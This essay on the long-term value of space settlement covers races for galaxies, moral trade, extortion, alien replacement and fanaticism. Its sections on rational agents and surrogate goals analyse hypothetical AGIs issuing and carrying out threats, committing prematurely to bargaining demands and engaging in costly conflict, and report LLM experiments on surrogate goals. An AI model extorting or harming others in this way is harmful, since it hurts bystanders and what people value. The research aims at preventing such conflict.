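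If there are no rivals, delay hardly matters. The region we could reach has a radius of about 16 billion light-years, and each year of waiting shrinks that radius by about one light-year. If we travel at close to the speed of light, we lose roughly four galaxies a year out of 20 billion. A group that spent 1,000 years thinking about how to avoid suffering would lose one five-millionth of the total.

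With a rival, it is misleading to compare the delay with the length of the journey. If both groups travel at the same speed to the same galaxy, the one that leaves 1,000 years earlier arrives 1,000 years earlier, however far away the galaxy is. The careful group could lose every galaxy that both of them want, unless it can travel faster. Sandberg gives the condition for overtaking a rival after a delay d, where L is the distance, v1 the rival's speed and v2 the speed of the group that waited:

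L/v1 − L/v2 > d

Over a billion light-years, probes travelling near the speed of light can make up a year's delay by going faster by only about a billionth of the speed of light. Making up a thousand years takes about a millionth. In Sandberg's model, the group with more resources can send faster probes, so a careful group with even slightly more resources than its rivals could often delay its launch and still arrive first. A group with fewer resources couldn't, and no group could catch up with a rival already travelling at the physical limit.

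Waiting may also be a good strategy for non-ethical reasons. In one of Sandberg's examples, two groups race to a star 200 light-years away. The richer one leaves immediately at 83% of the speed of light and arrives in 240 years. The poorer one can manage only 55%, which would take over 360 years, but if it first collects resources from nearby stars, it can get there in 214. The richer group could have done the same, so the example shows only that leaving immediately can be a mistake. Sandberg also expects sensible rivals to delay launching while their technology is still improving quickly. A careful group could do much of its thinking during that wait and lose nothing, unless a weaker rival launched early in secret.

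A careful group could also expand first and reflect later, like the patient altruist in Christiano's argument. That works well for deciding what to do with a galaxy after reaching it, but less well for preventing harm on the way. If the probes need millions of minds to build colonies, the group has to find out whether those minds would suffer before making them. If it wants to avoid a terrible war, it has to prepare before it meets its enemies. It also has to make sure that its colonies will still care about suffering when they start to reflect. But most of this is design work that a group can do once and copy to every probe, so it might take centuries rather than millions of years.

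The size of the delay is therefore a weak reason to expect compassionate groups to lose, except in a close race between equals. Their motivation may be a bigger problem. Many of the people who worry most about suffering doubt that anyone should settle space. Some of them would expand anyway, to stop a crueller group from getting there first. Others think it is worse to cause suffering than to fail to prevent it, and they may stay at home. If they do, the largest civilizations will tend to be those that care least about suffering, which would make by-product suffering on an astronomical scale more likely.

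### Rivals who don't want a deal

In many races, an agreement to slow down would help everyone. A group that wants happy people and a group that wants paperclips both lose if they burn galaxies to get ahead of each other, so each has a reason to stop if the other will. But a group that values expansion for its own sake doesn't regard the burned galaxies as a loss. The only way to deal with such a group may be to keep it from arising or growing.

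Hanson argues that coordination has to be in place by the time growth around Earth slows down, because after that the colonists at the front will be too far away for anyone to punish or reward. Sandberg disagrees about how many resources a race would burn, but he also thinks groups have to settle the ground rules before they lose contact.

The power to enforce such rules everywhere could itself be dangerous. Assadi cites Bryan Caplan's warning that a worldwide totalitarian state might be unusually stable, because its ruling elites would see no better way of life abroad and could let the economy stagnate without falling behind another country. Assadi thinks coordination between independent groups may be a more promising aim than a world government. But if competition usually overrides people's decisions, it might also override a decision to restrain it.

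How much danger is worth accepting depends on how bad the alternative would be, and Assadi leaves that open. Even agents that cared only about expansion would need to be intelligent enough to build spacecraft and solve unfamiliar problems. If consciousness comes with such intelligence, their galaxies would be full of experiences, though competition would favor pleasant experiences only if they made the agents better colonists. If it doesn't, the galaxies might be almost worthless. A classical utilitarian would see that as a huge loss, while someone mainly concerned with preventing suffering might prefer it to a civilization that was very happy on average but contained some suffering.

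## What happens when groups with different aims trade and threaten?

Rival groups that want different things can make a deal instead of racing or fighting, and the deal may give each group most of what it wants. This is why MacAskill's estimate of 5–10% for the value of a surviving future depends so heavily on bargaining. But groups that can bargain can also threaten each other.

*Moral trade* (Ord, 2015) describes exchanges that leave both sides thinking that the world is better or that they have better met their moral obligations. People with different moral views can both gain from a trade, just as two children can by swapping packed lunches when each prefers the other's. In Forethought's example, Annie wants people to recycle and Bob hates litter, so he starts recycling and she stops littering in return.

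### Dividing the galaxies

The gains could be much larger in space. Forethought imagines that most people would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia, while a smaller group of total utilitarians wants as many happy lives as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the utilitarians every other accessible galaxy. Both groups would then get nearly the best future they could hope for.

Suppose the utilitarians start with a 1% claim on every galaxy, and the majority cares little about any galaxy except the Milky Way. The utilitarians offer their share of the Milky Way in return for the majority's claims to the other 20 billion galaxies. If the majority accepts, it gets the whole Milky Way, and the utilitarians go from 1% of what they want to almost 100% without anyone changing their mind about ethics.

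Groups can also trade because they differ in when they want resources or how much risk they will accept. An impatient group might sell distant galaxies for goods it can enjoy now, and a cautious one might sell its claim to a galaxy that aliens may already have settled. Sometimes the same resources can serve two ideals. People who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom could agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise. Even if most people cared little about digital minds, a minority could offer them something in return for treating those minds better, as long as better treatment required few resources.

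### When both sides want everything

Trade works much less well if both groups hold linear views, because each will always want more galaxies. They can gain only if some use of resources is good by both standards. Forethought points out that similar groups may find this harder than very different ones. For example, two people who worship different gods have little to offer each other, since no act of worship satisfies both, but either could probably make a better deal with an environmentalist.

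Suppose each group's ideal use of a galaxy is worth 1 to that group and nothing to the other, while a compromise use is worth h to both. If each group gives up one galaxy of its own ideal to make two compromise galaxies, each loses 1 and gains 2h, so the deal is worthwhile only if h is more than 0.5. If h is 0.9, a group that starts with 1% of the galaxies could get up to 9% of what it wants. If h is 0.3, the group gains nothing from trade and stays at 1%. If value-efficiency is fat-tailed, h is probably low, because very few uses come close to either ideal and a compromise would have to come close to both.

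Much then depends on how many galaxies people with the right values hold compared with other people who have linear preferences. Forethought roughly guesses that people with the right values make up about ten times as large a share of those with linear preferences as they do of the whole population. If they are one in 1,000 of everyone, they might be one in 100 of those who want ever more galaxies. Forethought is optimistic because few people today have values on a cosmic scale, and those who do tend to be altruists. But great wealth could give many more people linear preferences, including the galaxy collectors from the earlier example.

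Deals might be cheaper if made early, because someone who isn't yet rich may sell a claim to distant galaxies for a comfortable life, while someone who already has every comfort may want the galaxies. Bad institutions could prevent these deals. If a few people hold all the power, perhaps none of them will have the right values. A majority could also ban what a minority values most.

### Harm that nobody wants for its own sake

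Some trades come close to extortion. A dealer who is paid often enough to free caged birds may catch more of them. A threat goes further, because the person making it proposes harm only to get something for not doing it. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been involved.

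Alice doesn't want to hurt the animals. Doing so would leave her worse off, and she would much rather have Bob's resources. But if she has committed to carrying out her threat and Bob refuses, perhaps because he misjudges her or has resolved never to give in to threats, she may hurt the animals even though both of them lose by it.

Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* calls threats of this kind "an important form of agential s-risks", meaning s-risks in which someone intends the harm. Incidental suffering happens wherever it is convenient for someone, but a threat works only because its target cares about what would happen, so an executed threat could fall on exactly what the target values most. If the target is a civilization whose main concern is preventing suffering, executing the threat could mean causing suffering. Such a civilization might cause very little suffering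 if it had no rivals, but with one hostile neighbor it might live in a universe with more suffering than if nobody had cared about suffering at all.

### Why rational agents still end up in conflict

It is puzzling that intelligent agents, such as artificial general intelligences (AGIs), would ever carry out threats or go to war. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* defines costly conflict as an outcome that is worse for everyone involved than another they could have had. Agents who understand this should look for the better outcome and agree on it.

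In the earlier example, two countries agree that the first has a 60% chance of winning a war. If the disputed territory is worth 100 to each and each would lose 20 by fighting, whoever wins, the first expects 40 from war and the second expects 20, so both should prefer a 60–40 split. If they can't divide the territory, they could draw lots with the same odds and still avoid the losses from fighting.

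The political scientist James Fearon gave explanations for why such deals fail. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, Clifton (2020) considers two of them the most plausible. One is private information. If each country has its own reasons to think it has an 80% chance of winning, each expects 60 from war, and no division of 100 gives both of them 60. They can't solve this just by telling each other what they know, because each would gain by exaggerating its strength.

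The other explanation is that agents can't always commit to a deal. Suppose the first country's chance of winning will rise from 60% to 90% next year. The second country expects 20 from a war today but −10 from a war next year, so by then it would have to accept almost any demand. If the first country can't commit to keeping today's division, the second may attack now, even though both would prefer a lasting division.

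Better technology could make promises easier to keep, but it could also make agents commit too soon. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If it takes time to check what the other has done, both may bind their successors before learning that the demands add up to 120%. Each could promise to back down in that case, but doing so may encourage the other to demand more.

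### How little harm it takes to cancel the good

Executed threats can matter even if they are rare, because the formula for a future's value multiplies each use's share of resources by its value-efficiency. Suppose altruists put 10% of all resources to the best use, with a value-efficiency of 1, and ordinary uses have a value-efficiency of 0. The future is then worth 0.10. If executed threats take 0.1% of resources at a value-efficiency of −1, they subtract only 0.001, leaving 0.099. If their value-efficiency is −100, they subtract 0.1, which cancels all the value the altruists created.

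A figure of −100 could mean that severe suffering takes far fewer resources to produce than happiness does, or that it counts for much more morally. If neither is true, executed threats matter much only if they take up a large share of resources. Forethought calculates that threats using 1% of resources in an otherwise perfect future would lower its value by only two percentage points for a classical utilitarian, even if they caused the worst possible harm. For someone who gives bads 100 times the weight, the same future would have a value of 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which is worse than nothing.

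Forethought also asks whether trade would lead to a mostly-great future according to different moral views, assuming executed threats use a small but meaningful share of resources.

| Moral view | If bads don't weigh much more than goods | If bads weigh much more |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, goods and bads counted jointly | Likely | Unlikely |
| Bounded, goods and bads counted separately | Unlikely, and worth zero at most | Unlikely, and probably negative |
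| Unbounded | Uncertain, but unlikely if rival ideals can't share resources | Unlikely |

The verdicts on bounded views follow from the earlier star example, in which one bad star kept the future from being mostly great only if goods and bads were counted separately. Executed threats would do far more harm than one bad star, perhaps enough to reach the limit on bads. That harm would cancel the good if the two limits are equally far from zero, and outweigh it if the limit on bads is much further from zero or doesn't exist. On an unbounded view, there is a problem even without threats, because people with the right values may get only the small share of galaxies they started with.

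If everyone could prevent such threats, trade would fail to produce a mostly-great future only on the unbounded views. Forethought concludes that we should try hard to prevent threats, even if doing so requires some sacrifice.

Threats can also destroy value when nobody carries them out. If the altruists in the example give half of their resources to extortionists, who use them for something worthless, the value of the future falls from 0.10 to 0.05 without anyone suffering. Groups with good values may be especially vulnerable to extortion if they are less willing to make threats. Laws already forbid many threats, but Forethought doubts that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented the relevant ones, or that such a system would last. Groups may struggle even to agree on which proposals count as threats.

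### Giving threats a harmless target

One proposed remedy accepts that agents will sometimes make threats and tries to make carrying them out harmless. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann introduced the name "surrogate goal" in 2017.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) illustrates surrogate goals with a business dispute. Bob has an AI agent that makes decisions for him, and Alice might threaten to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob unless he leaves a market. Bob therefore designs his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses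 and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

The change is attractive because Alice is no worse off, so she has no reason to resist it, and Bob doesn't have to work out what a fair settlement would be. But a surrogate goal doesn't protect him from extortion, since his agent gives in as often as before. In the galaxy example, it could remove the loss from executed threats but not the fall from 0.10 to 0.05.

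Alice also has to believe that the agent really cares about the surrogate and find it at least as good a target as the original goal. The second condition is difficult to arrange when the two sides know little about each other. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) considers a threatener who privately knows how much it would lose by carrying out each threat, for instance because of its reputation. A surrogate that is only slightly more attractive than the original goal may fail to draw such a threat away from it. One that is much more attractive could give the threatener an extra reason to make threats, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

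DiGiovanni discusses a problem familiar from insurance. An agent may start making bigger demands once conflict would do it less harm. It might ask for 60% where it would otherwise have asked for 50%, and other agents who expected this would have a reason not to cooperate with its surrogate goal. The order of decisions may therefore be crucial. If someone adopts the surrogate goal first, the agent that later sets the demands really does mind the new threats. Someone who sets the demands first already knows that failure will do little harm.

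Oesterheld and colleagues ran the first experiments on surrogate goals in language models, using older systems such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally severe surrogate threat to burn money, and tested whether a model would respond to both in the same way. Simply instructing the models to do this worked poorly. Further training on examples worked best, and a three-step procedure came close. The model first decides whether it faces a surrogate threat, then rewrites it as an ordinary one, and then answers the rewritten version in a fresh conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals.

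The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by about 1–5% at most, compared with about 9% for the models with extra training. These results suggest that building a surrogate goal is feasible when the agent's only choice is whether to give in. They don't show that a real threatener would believe in it, or what the agent should do if it could also fight back or a third party is involved.

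### Playing the same game for better stakes

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off as they would have been without it, however they would have bargained. Another kind is an agreement to honor the result of a simulated war. Single combat between champions is an old precedent for such an agreement.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show how this can work in a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. In this version, the second driver can also concede, which would give the first driver a payoff of 8 and the second 0, but never does so voluntarily because swerving is always better for the second driver. The drivers agree in advance to play a substitute game, then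 use the concession and side payments to produce better payoffs.

| Choices | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so both drivers have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. They don't have to agree about who would have backed down. But the worst outcome has to stay bad, or they would dare more often. In this version, if both dare, they draw lots and actually crash with a probability of 5/12. They could get the same payoffs by swerving and each destroying something worth 5 to them. The drivers would have no reason to prefer either method, but anyone else whom a crash would hurt would prefer the second.

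The method needs some unused source of gain. Without the option to concede, three of the four outcomes already have the highest possible total, 6, and side payments alone can't improve the game. When Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested 50,000 random games at each of several sizes, payments made safe improvements much more common and larger. But payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to choose, since each player could hold out for the one that paid it most.

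### Would capable agents bargain their way out?

There is a good case that groups with different aims would avoid carrying out threats. Doing so wastes resources, and agents able to settle galaxies should be able to find the alternatives that people have already thought of. DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) also gives conditions under which each agent would choose to take part and none would end up worse off than if it had fully given in to the others' demands.

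However, the conditions are demanding. Agents must be able to check how others would have behaved in different circumstances, and they must not expect anyone who stays out of the arrangement to punish them for joining. The proof also assumes that the agents all commit independently, though DiGiovanni thinks this may not be essential.

Capable agents may also inherit bad commitments from less capable ones. DiGiovanni gives the example of developers who, as a precaution, forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. Agents may also have no reason to bargain their way out of some conflicts. Clifton notes that AGIs might not mind a conflict that is terrible by human standards.

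Given this reply, executed threats would probably use only a small share of resources, but a small share may be enough to make the future negative overall. If altruists put 10% of resources to the best use, as in the example, a classical utilitarian who thinks happiness and suffering take equal resources to produce could still call the future positive if threats used almost 10%. Someone who gives suffering 100 times the weight would need the share to stay below 0.1%. Unlikely disasters matter too, since a 1% chance that threats use 10% of resources has the same expected harm as a certainty that they use 0.1%.

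Very little published work helps to tell these cases apart. Forethought calls public writing on threats "very limited", partly because researchers worry that spreading knowledge of them could make threats more likely. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that they haven't studied the subject much themselves. Their conclusions start from an assumed share of resources, and DiGiovanni's agenda is about preventing conflict and doesn't estimate how often agents would carry out threats. Any estimate of that frequency is therefore mostly a guess, and on views that give suffering great weight, the guess can determine whether the expected value of the future is positive or negative.

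## What would happen to the same resources without us?

Bargains and threats matter only if somebody else wants the same galaxies, and any such rivals might also use the resources humanity would leave behind if it went extinct. Yet most estimates of astronomical value count extinction as zero. That is right only if nobody else would use those resources, no valuable successor would follow us on Earth, and whatever already exists elsewhere has no net value or would be the same with or without us. MacAskill and Moorhouse's scale avoids the problem by defining zero as an extinction that leaves no valuable successor, though a real extinction might leave one.

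A simple correction is

value added by us = V(ours) − q × V(others)

V(ours) is the value our civilization would get from its resources, V(others) is the value others would get from all of those resources, and q is the share they would actually take in our absence. Our survival therefore adds V(ours) − q × V(others). Suppose our future is worth 100. If others would take 70% of the resources and use them 80% as well as we would, they would produce 56, so our survival adds 44 rather than 100. If V(others) were −50 instead, others would produce −35, and our survival would add 100 + 35 = 135. In that case, even someone who expects our future to be worth −20 should prefer that we survive, because our survival would still add −20 + 35 = 15.

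### Is a human future better than an empty one?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) made the best-known attempt to answer this question in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They first imagine today's world, including its wild animals, spreading into space. Total welfare is positive if they weight each animal by its number of neurons, but negative if they use the square root of that number, which gives insects far more weight. They therefore put more trust in an argument about what future people will want.

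Future people might want what we would want after careful reflection, the opposite of that, or things we don't care about either way. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the opposite is by far the least likely. Even an AI that maximizes paperclips would be indifferent to happy people, as we are to paperclips. So they expect far more resources to go into deliberately creating value than into deliberately creating suffering, and conclude that settling space is good in expectation on most moral views on which welfare matters, though not on strongly suffering-focused ones.

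DiGiovanni disputed this in a 2021 critique, arguing that civilizations that last will tend to favor spreading life, and that suffering may spread with it even if nobody wants it. DiGiovanni also argues that if a good future needs several things to go right together, while intense pain is bad on its own, a future could easily miss most of what is good and still contain a great deal of what is bad. DiGiovanni grants that this second argument is weaker for anyone who thinks simple pleasures can make up for simple pains.

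There is also a moral objection. If enough happiness can always outweigh suffering, then a world where everyone flourishes and nobody suffers is worse than some world with a vast number of people in agony and an even larger number whose lives are barely worth living. Philosophers call this the very repugnant conclusion. DiGiovanni thinks it gives us good reason to take seriously the view that no amount of happiness makes up for extreme suffering. On that view, a mostly happy human future could still be worse than an empty universe. Pilz, Bergman and colleagues also argue, in a later reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, that preventing extinction could be bad in expectation.

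Brauner and Grosse-Holz show why it helps less than it seems to leave the decision to our descendants, who could refuse to settle space if they found that it would be bad. In their example, there is an even chance that we would adopt a suffering-focused view after reflection, and an even chance that the people in control will be good rather than indifferent.

| View we would reach | Indifferent people in control | Good people in control |
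|---|---|---|
| Suffering-focused | −100 | −10, or 0 if they can call it off |
| Balanced | −5 | 100 |

The option to stop raises the average from −3.75 to −1.25. It does nothing about the −100, because indifferent people wouldn't use it.

### How common are expanding civilizations?

Another species on Earth could replace humanity. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that it would have hundreds of millions of years to evolve and build a civilization. In a 2023 comment quoted in Maxime Riché's *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025), MacAskill said one could reasonably assign a 90% chance to another technologically capable species evolving here, and a 90% chance to aliens settling the systems we would have settled. If those chances are independent, and the new species would also settle space, the chance that somebody would replace us is 99%. If the replacement were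 as good as us, we would add only 1% of the naive figure. Ord replied that he thought it more likely that we are alone in the part of the universe we can affect.

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) ask why we are here so soon. They assume that life must get through several very unlikely steps before it can produce a civilization. With n such steps, the chance of finishing within a time T is proportional to T^n. If n is 6, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce a civilization. Most stars will outlast the Sun, some lasting about two thousand times as long, so most civilizations should appear long after ours.

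Hanson et al. (2021) suggest that expanding civilizations will soon fill the universe, so a civilization like ours could only have evolved early, before others took the space. They also infer that these civilizations expand at close to the speed of light, because we would probably see slower ones in the sky. They estimate that these civilizations already control 40–50% of the volume of the universe and that we could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

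If this is right, q is probably close to 1, since our neighbors would expand into the space we left empty. Our own share would also be much smaller than the 20 billion galaxies that Forethought thinks we could affect. Hanson and colleagues expect each civilization to end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, or at most about 0.15% of that number.

The argument is ingenious, but it relies on the unlikely steps and on long-lived stars having habitable planets. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, notes that other researchers have strongly challenged the first assumption, and offers a model that doesn't need it. Every galaxy has the same small chance per billion years, λ, of starting an expansion that makes the regions it reaches unable to produce observers like us. The fraction of the universe filled by now is

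f = 1 − e^(−kλ)

where k depends on how fast the expansions travel and when they could first begin. At a tenth of the speed of light, half of the universe is full today if about one galaxy in a million has ever started an expansion. Near the speed of light, one in a billion is enough. Ten times the half-filling rate would fill 99.9% of the universe, while a hundredth of it would leave over 99% empty. Nobody knows λ to anything like that precision, so before we consider our own existence, we should expect a universe that is either nearly full or nearly empty.

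We can't clearly infer from our existence whether the universe is nearly empty or nearly full, because we could only have evolved in an unfilled region, however rare those are. Kipping shows that the answer depends on how we reason from the fact that we exist. If we treat ourselves as a random pick from the observers who actually exist, that fact gives us little reason to favor either case. If we favor universes with more observers, the best guess is in between, at about 63% full, because the number of observers is proportional to λ·e^(−kλ), which is highest there.

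*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) gives a 42% chance that the observable universe contains other civilizations able to communicate. This is weak evidence about q. The calculation starts from an expected number of one communicating civilization, a baseline chosen because ours is the only one we know of. Also, a civilization that sends signals may never settle another star.

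Riché (2025), in *Other civilizations would claim 84% of our cosmic resources*, estimates q directly, using earlier models by Lukas Finnveden and Tristan Cook. The best guess is 84% and the conservative figure is 64%. Both figures depend on the assumption that when we make a choice, we should also count the matching choices of exact copies of us elsewhere in a vast universe. A universe with more civilizations contains more of these copies, so the estimates give it more weight. For someone who counts only what their own actions cause, Riché finds it mostly wrong to say that others would take most of our resources.

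The 84% is therefore too high for readers who reject this way of making decisions, unless a successor from Earth is likely. Riché's figures could be too low because they leave out such successors, but they could also be too high because they leave out the resources that would decay before anyone else arrived.

### Would it matter who took them?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect other civilizations to use the resources worse than we would, by our standards. What we would value after reflection probably depends partly on human brains and human culture, so our descendants are more likely than aliens to share those values. They argue that this should sway people who are pessimistic about the human future more than it sways optimists.

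The table applies their formula to invented numbers. Suppose that other civilizations produce half as much good relative to bad as we do, and 70% as much good and bad combined. Suppose also that the chance that they replace us is 30%, which DiGiovanni reports as Brauner and Grosse-Holz's guess.

| Opinion of our future | Ours (good − bad) | Theirs (good − bad) | Expected value if we go extinct | Value added by us |
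|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 40 − 60 = −20 | 17.5 − 52.5 = −35 | −10.5 | −9.5 |
| Mildly optimistic | 60 − 40 = 20 | 30 − 40 = −10 | −3 | 23 |
| Very optimistic | 75 − 25 = 50 | 42 − 28 = 14 | 4.2 | 45.8 |

The pessimist's figure improves by more than half but stays negative. DiGiovanni's general condition is that a pessimist should want humanity to survive only if the others' use of the resources would be more than 1/q times as bad as ours. With q at 30%, their use would have to be more than 3.3 times as bad, but here it is only 1.75 times as bad. With q at 84%, the threshold falls to about 1.2, and the pessimist's figure rises from −9.5 to +9.4. Whether a pessimist should welcome our survival can therefore depend on how many aliens there are. DiGiovanni adds that others would start millions or billions of years later and reach fewer galaxies, which lowers q.

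We have very little evidence about how good other civilizations would be, because we have seen only one. Tomasik thinks that humans are unusually compassionate compared with other animals and that a random replacement would probably be less so. Knutsson suggested that any species would have to learn to cooperate before it could settle space, but Tomasik answered that harsh rulers or fierce loyalty to one's own group could also keep the peace. DiGiovanni weighs humanity's growing concern for outsiders against factory farming and genocide. If competition favors people who want to expand whatever the consequences, it presumably favors aliens like that too.

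Riché proposes assuming, until we learn more, that our civilization would be about as good as any other that settles space. This is a reasonable default for someone with no view about what makes a future good, but most people have one. If almost any intelligent species would come to agree with us after reflection, V(others) is close to V(ours), and little value is lost if another species replaces us. If hardly any would, most of what they did might be worthless to us. V(others) would then be near zero, and the naive figure would be about right.

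If others would use the same resources nearly as well as we would, preventing extinction becomes less important compared with improving the future we get. In MacAskill's example, perfecting the future would gain 36 times as much as removing the risk. If we add only 44% of the naive figure, the factor rises to about 82. In *The convergent path to the stars*, Riché makes an exception for work on keeping AI aligned with human values, because an AI that destroyed humanity would probably settle space itself, so making it better would still matter.

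Even a benevolent replacement for humanity can't make up for some losses. Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* discusses philosophers who think humanity's existence is valuable in itself, apart from the welfare of future people. Anyone who agrees should add that value to V(ours) and subtract nothing from it for aliens. But this value need not grow with the number of galaxies we control, so it may not be astronomical.

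### Could our descendants relieve suffering that already exists?

Suffering that already exists elsewhere doesn't affect the comparison unless somebody changes it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think our descendants might find a lot of it and help, which would give even strongly suffering-focused people a reason to want humanity to survive. The sufferers might be alien animals, or things we don't yet think can suffer.

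They offer a rough calculation, which they call wild guesses. There is a 20% chance that the universe is already full of beings or things that matter morally. If it is, altruists spend 25% of their resources on relieving what is bad there. For every 40 units of resources that people spend on altruism, they spend one on deliberately making things worse. Relieving a unit of suffering takes the same resources as creating one. As a share of all this spending, the suffering relieved and created are then

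relieved: 0.20 × 0.25 × (1 − 1/40) ≈ 4.9%

created: 1/40 = 2.5%

So humanity would relieve about twice as much suffering as it created. They describe this as an upper bound, since altruists might run out of suffering to relieve.

DiGiovanni accepts the other guesses but thinks the ratio of 40 to 1 is far too optimistic and puts it at 10 to 1 at most, because some well-meaning people would increase extreme suffering by spreading life or helping aliens have more descendants. At 10 to 1, humanity would relieve 4.5% and create 10%. The two amounts would be equal at 21 to 1, and no one has evidence precise enough to distinguish a ratio of 40 to 1 from one of 10 to 1.

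A bigger gap in the calculation is that it counts only the suffering people create on purpose, and leaves out what they might cause while making goods, running simulations or expanding. If this unintended suffering came to even another 2.5% of the same spending, it would cancel the advantage at 40 to 1. The possibility of relief still gives pessimists good reason to think somewhat better of human survival, and DiGiovanni agrees that it counts in that direction.

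Wild animals on Earth are the clearest case, since we know they exist and many probably suffer. If people improved these animals' lives and never took them to other planets, there could be much less wild suffering than if humanity died out. DiGiovanni considers this one of the strongest suffering-focused arguments for preventing extinction, but doubts that people would make the effort. Machines that feel nothing might also be able to help the animals without us.

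### What pessimism doesn't justify

DiGiovanni explicitly rejects any attempt to make extinction more likely, above all by violence. Such an attempt could badly discredit the cause of reducing suffering, would be deeply uncooperative towards people with other values, and could bring about catastrophes that humanity survives in a worse state. Moral uncertainty and common sense also count against it. These reasons apply even to someone who thinks an empty universe would be better. The calculations above strengthen the case against it, because a modest change in q or in the guess about altruism can reverse the pessimist's conclusion.

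Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that, in practice, efforts to prevent extinction often also prevent smaller disasters and help countries cooperate. They roughly estimate that, for risks other than AI, preventing the smaller disasters has about half as much long-term impact as preventing extinction. DiGiovanni agrees that cooperation is valuable, but thinks that people who mainly want more of it should promote it directly. DiGiovanni would rather longtermists work on reducing s-risks and improving the lives of future beings, since people can support both whether or not they think the human future will be good overall.

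## Can an average over all possible optimizers settle the matter?

If we don't know which optimizer will shape the far future, we could take an average by giving each one a probability and calculating the expected value. We then wouldn't have to choose just one.

The least likely optimizer can contribute nearly all of the expected value. Suppose a perfect optimizer has a one-in-a-million chance of shaping the future and would make it worth 10^12. A mixed society has a 50% chance and would make it worth 1,000. Otherwise humanity soon goes extinct and the future is worth nothing. The perfect optimizer contributes 10^-6 × 10^12 = 1,000,000 to the expected value, and the mixed society contributes 0.5 × 1,000 = 500. So 99.95% of the expected value comes from a future that almost certainly won't happen.

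The total also depends mainly on the probability we know least about. If the one-in-a-million chance should have been one in ten million, the total falls by about 90%, whereas raising the mixed society's chance from 50% to 90% adds only 0.04%. Studies of war, trade and moral psychology can help us estimate the mixed society's chance, but it is hard to imagine what evidence could distinguish one in a million from one in ten million.

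A very unlikely optimizer doesn't always dominate the average. In the first worked example, the perfect optimizer's future was worth 100 and the mixed society's 4.94, so a one-in-a-million chance of perfection would hardly have affected the result. The unlikely optimizer dominates only when the factor by which its future is better exceeds the factor by which it is less likely. Here the mixed society is 500,000 times as likely, but the perfect optimizer's future is a billion times as good.

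### Better odds or a bigger prize

Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for letting tiny probabilities of enormous value decide what is best. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, applies the term to disasters as well. A fanatic would give up any good outcome for a tiny chance of something sufficiently better, and would accept any bad outcome to avoid a tiny chance of something sufficiently worse.

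This is surprisingly hard to avoid, even though it sounds unreasonable. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with a probability of 0.999. The next ticket gives 100 years, with a probability of 0.999 × 0.999. Each swap makes the prize ten times as large and cuts its probability by 0.1%, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 swaps, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

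Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking such gambles must have one of three unattractive features. It can be reckless, so that any certain good is worse than an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. It can be timid, so that sometimes no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a tiny drop in probability. Or it can be non-transitive, so that A is better than B and B is better than C, but A isn't better than C. If the ranking is transitive and no swap along the way is bad, the last ticket must be better than the first.

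An expected value calculation is reckless if there is no limit on how valuable an outcome can be. Total utilitarianism sets no such limit.

### What it costs to be timid

One way to be timid is to put a ceiling on value. Suppose 10 billion happy years would bring a life close to the ceiling, and someone must choose between two bets on a fair coin. The first gives 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The extra happy years add almost no value, so the first bet can come out better because of that one second of misery, even though heads has a probability of one half.

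A ceiling can also make our choices depend on places we can't affect. If enough wonderful things happened in remote galaxies long ago, the world is already near its ceiling, and ending extreme poverty on Earth would add almost nothing. A ceiling doesn't rule out long shots either. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost sure that the past was good too. If the historians are right, the world is near its ceiling and helping everyone alive adds very little. It might therefore be better to choose a policy that helps only a few people, and only if an unlikely conspiracy theory about a horrible past is true.

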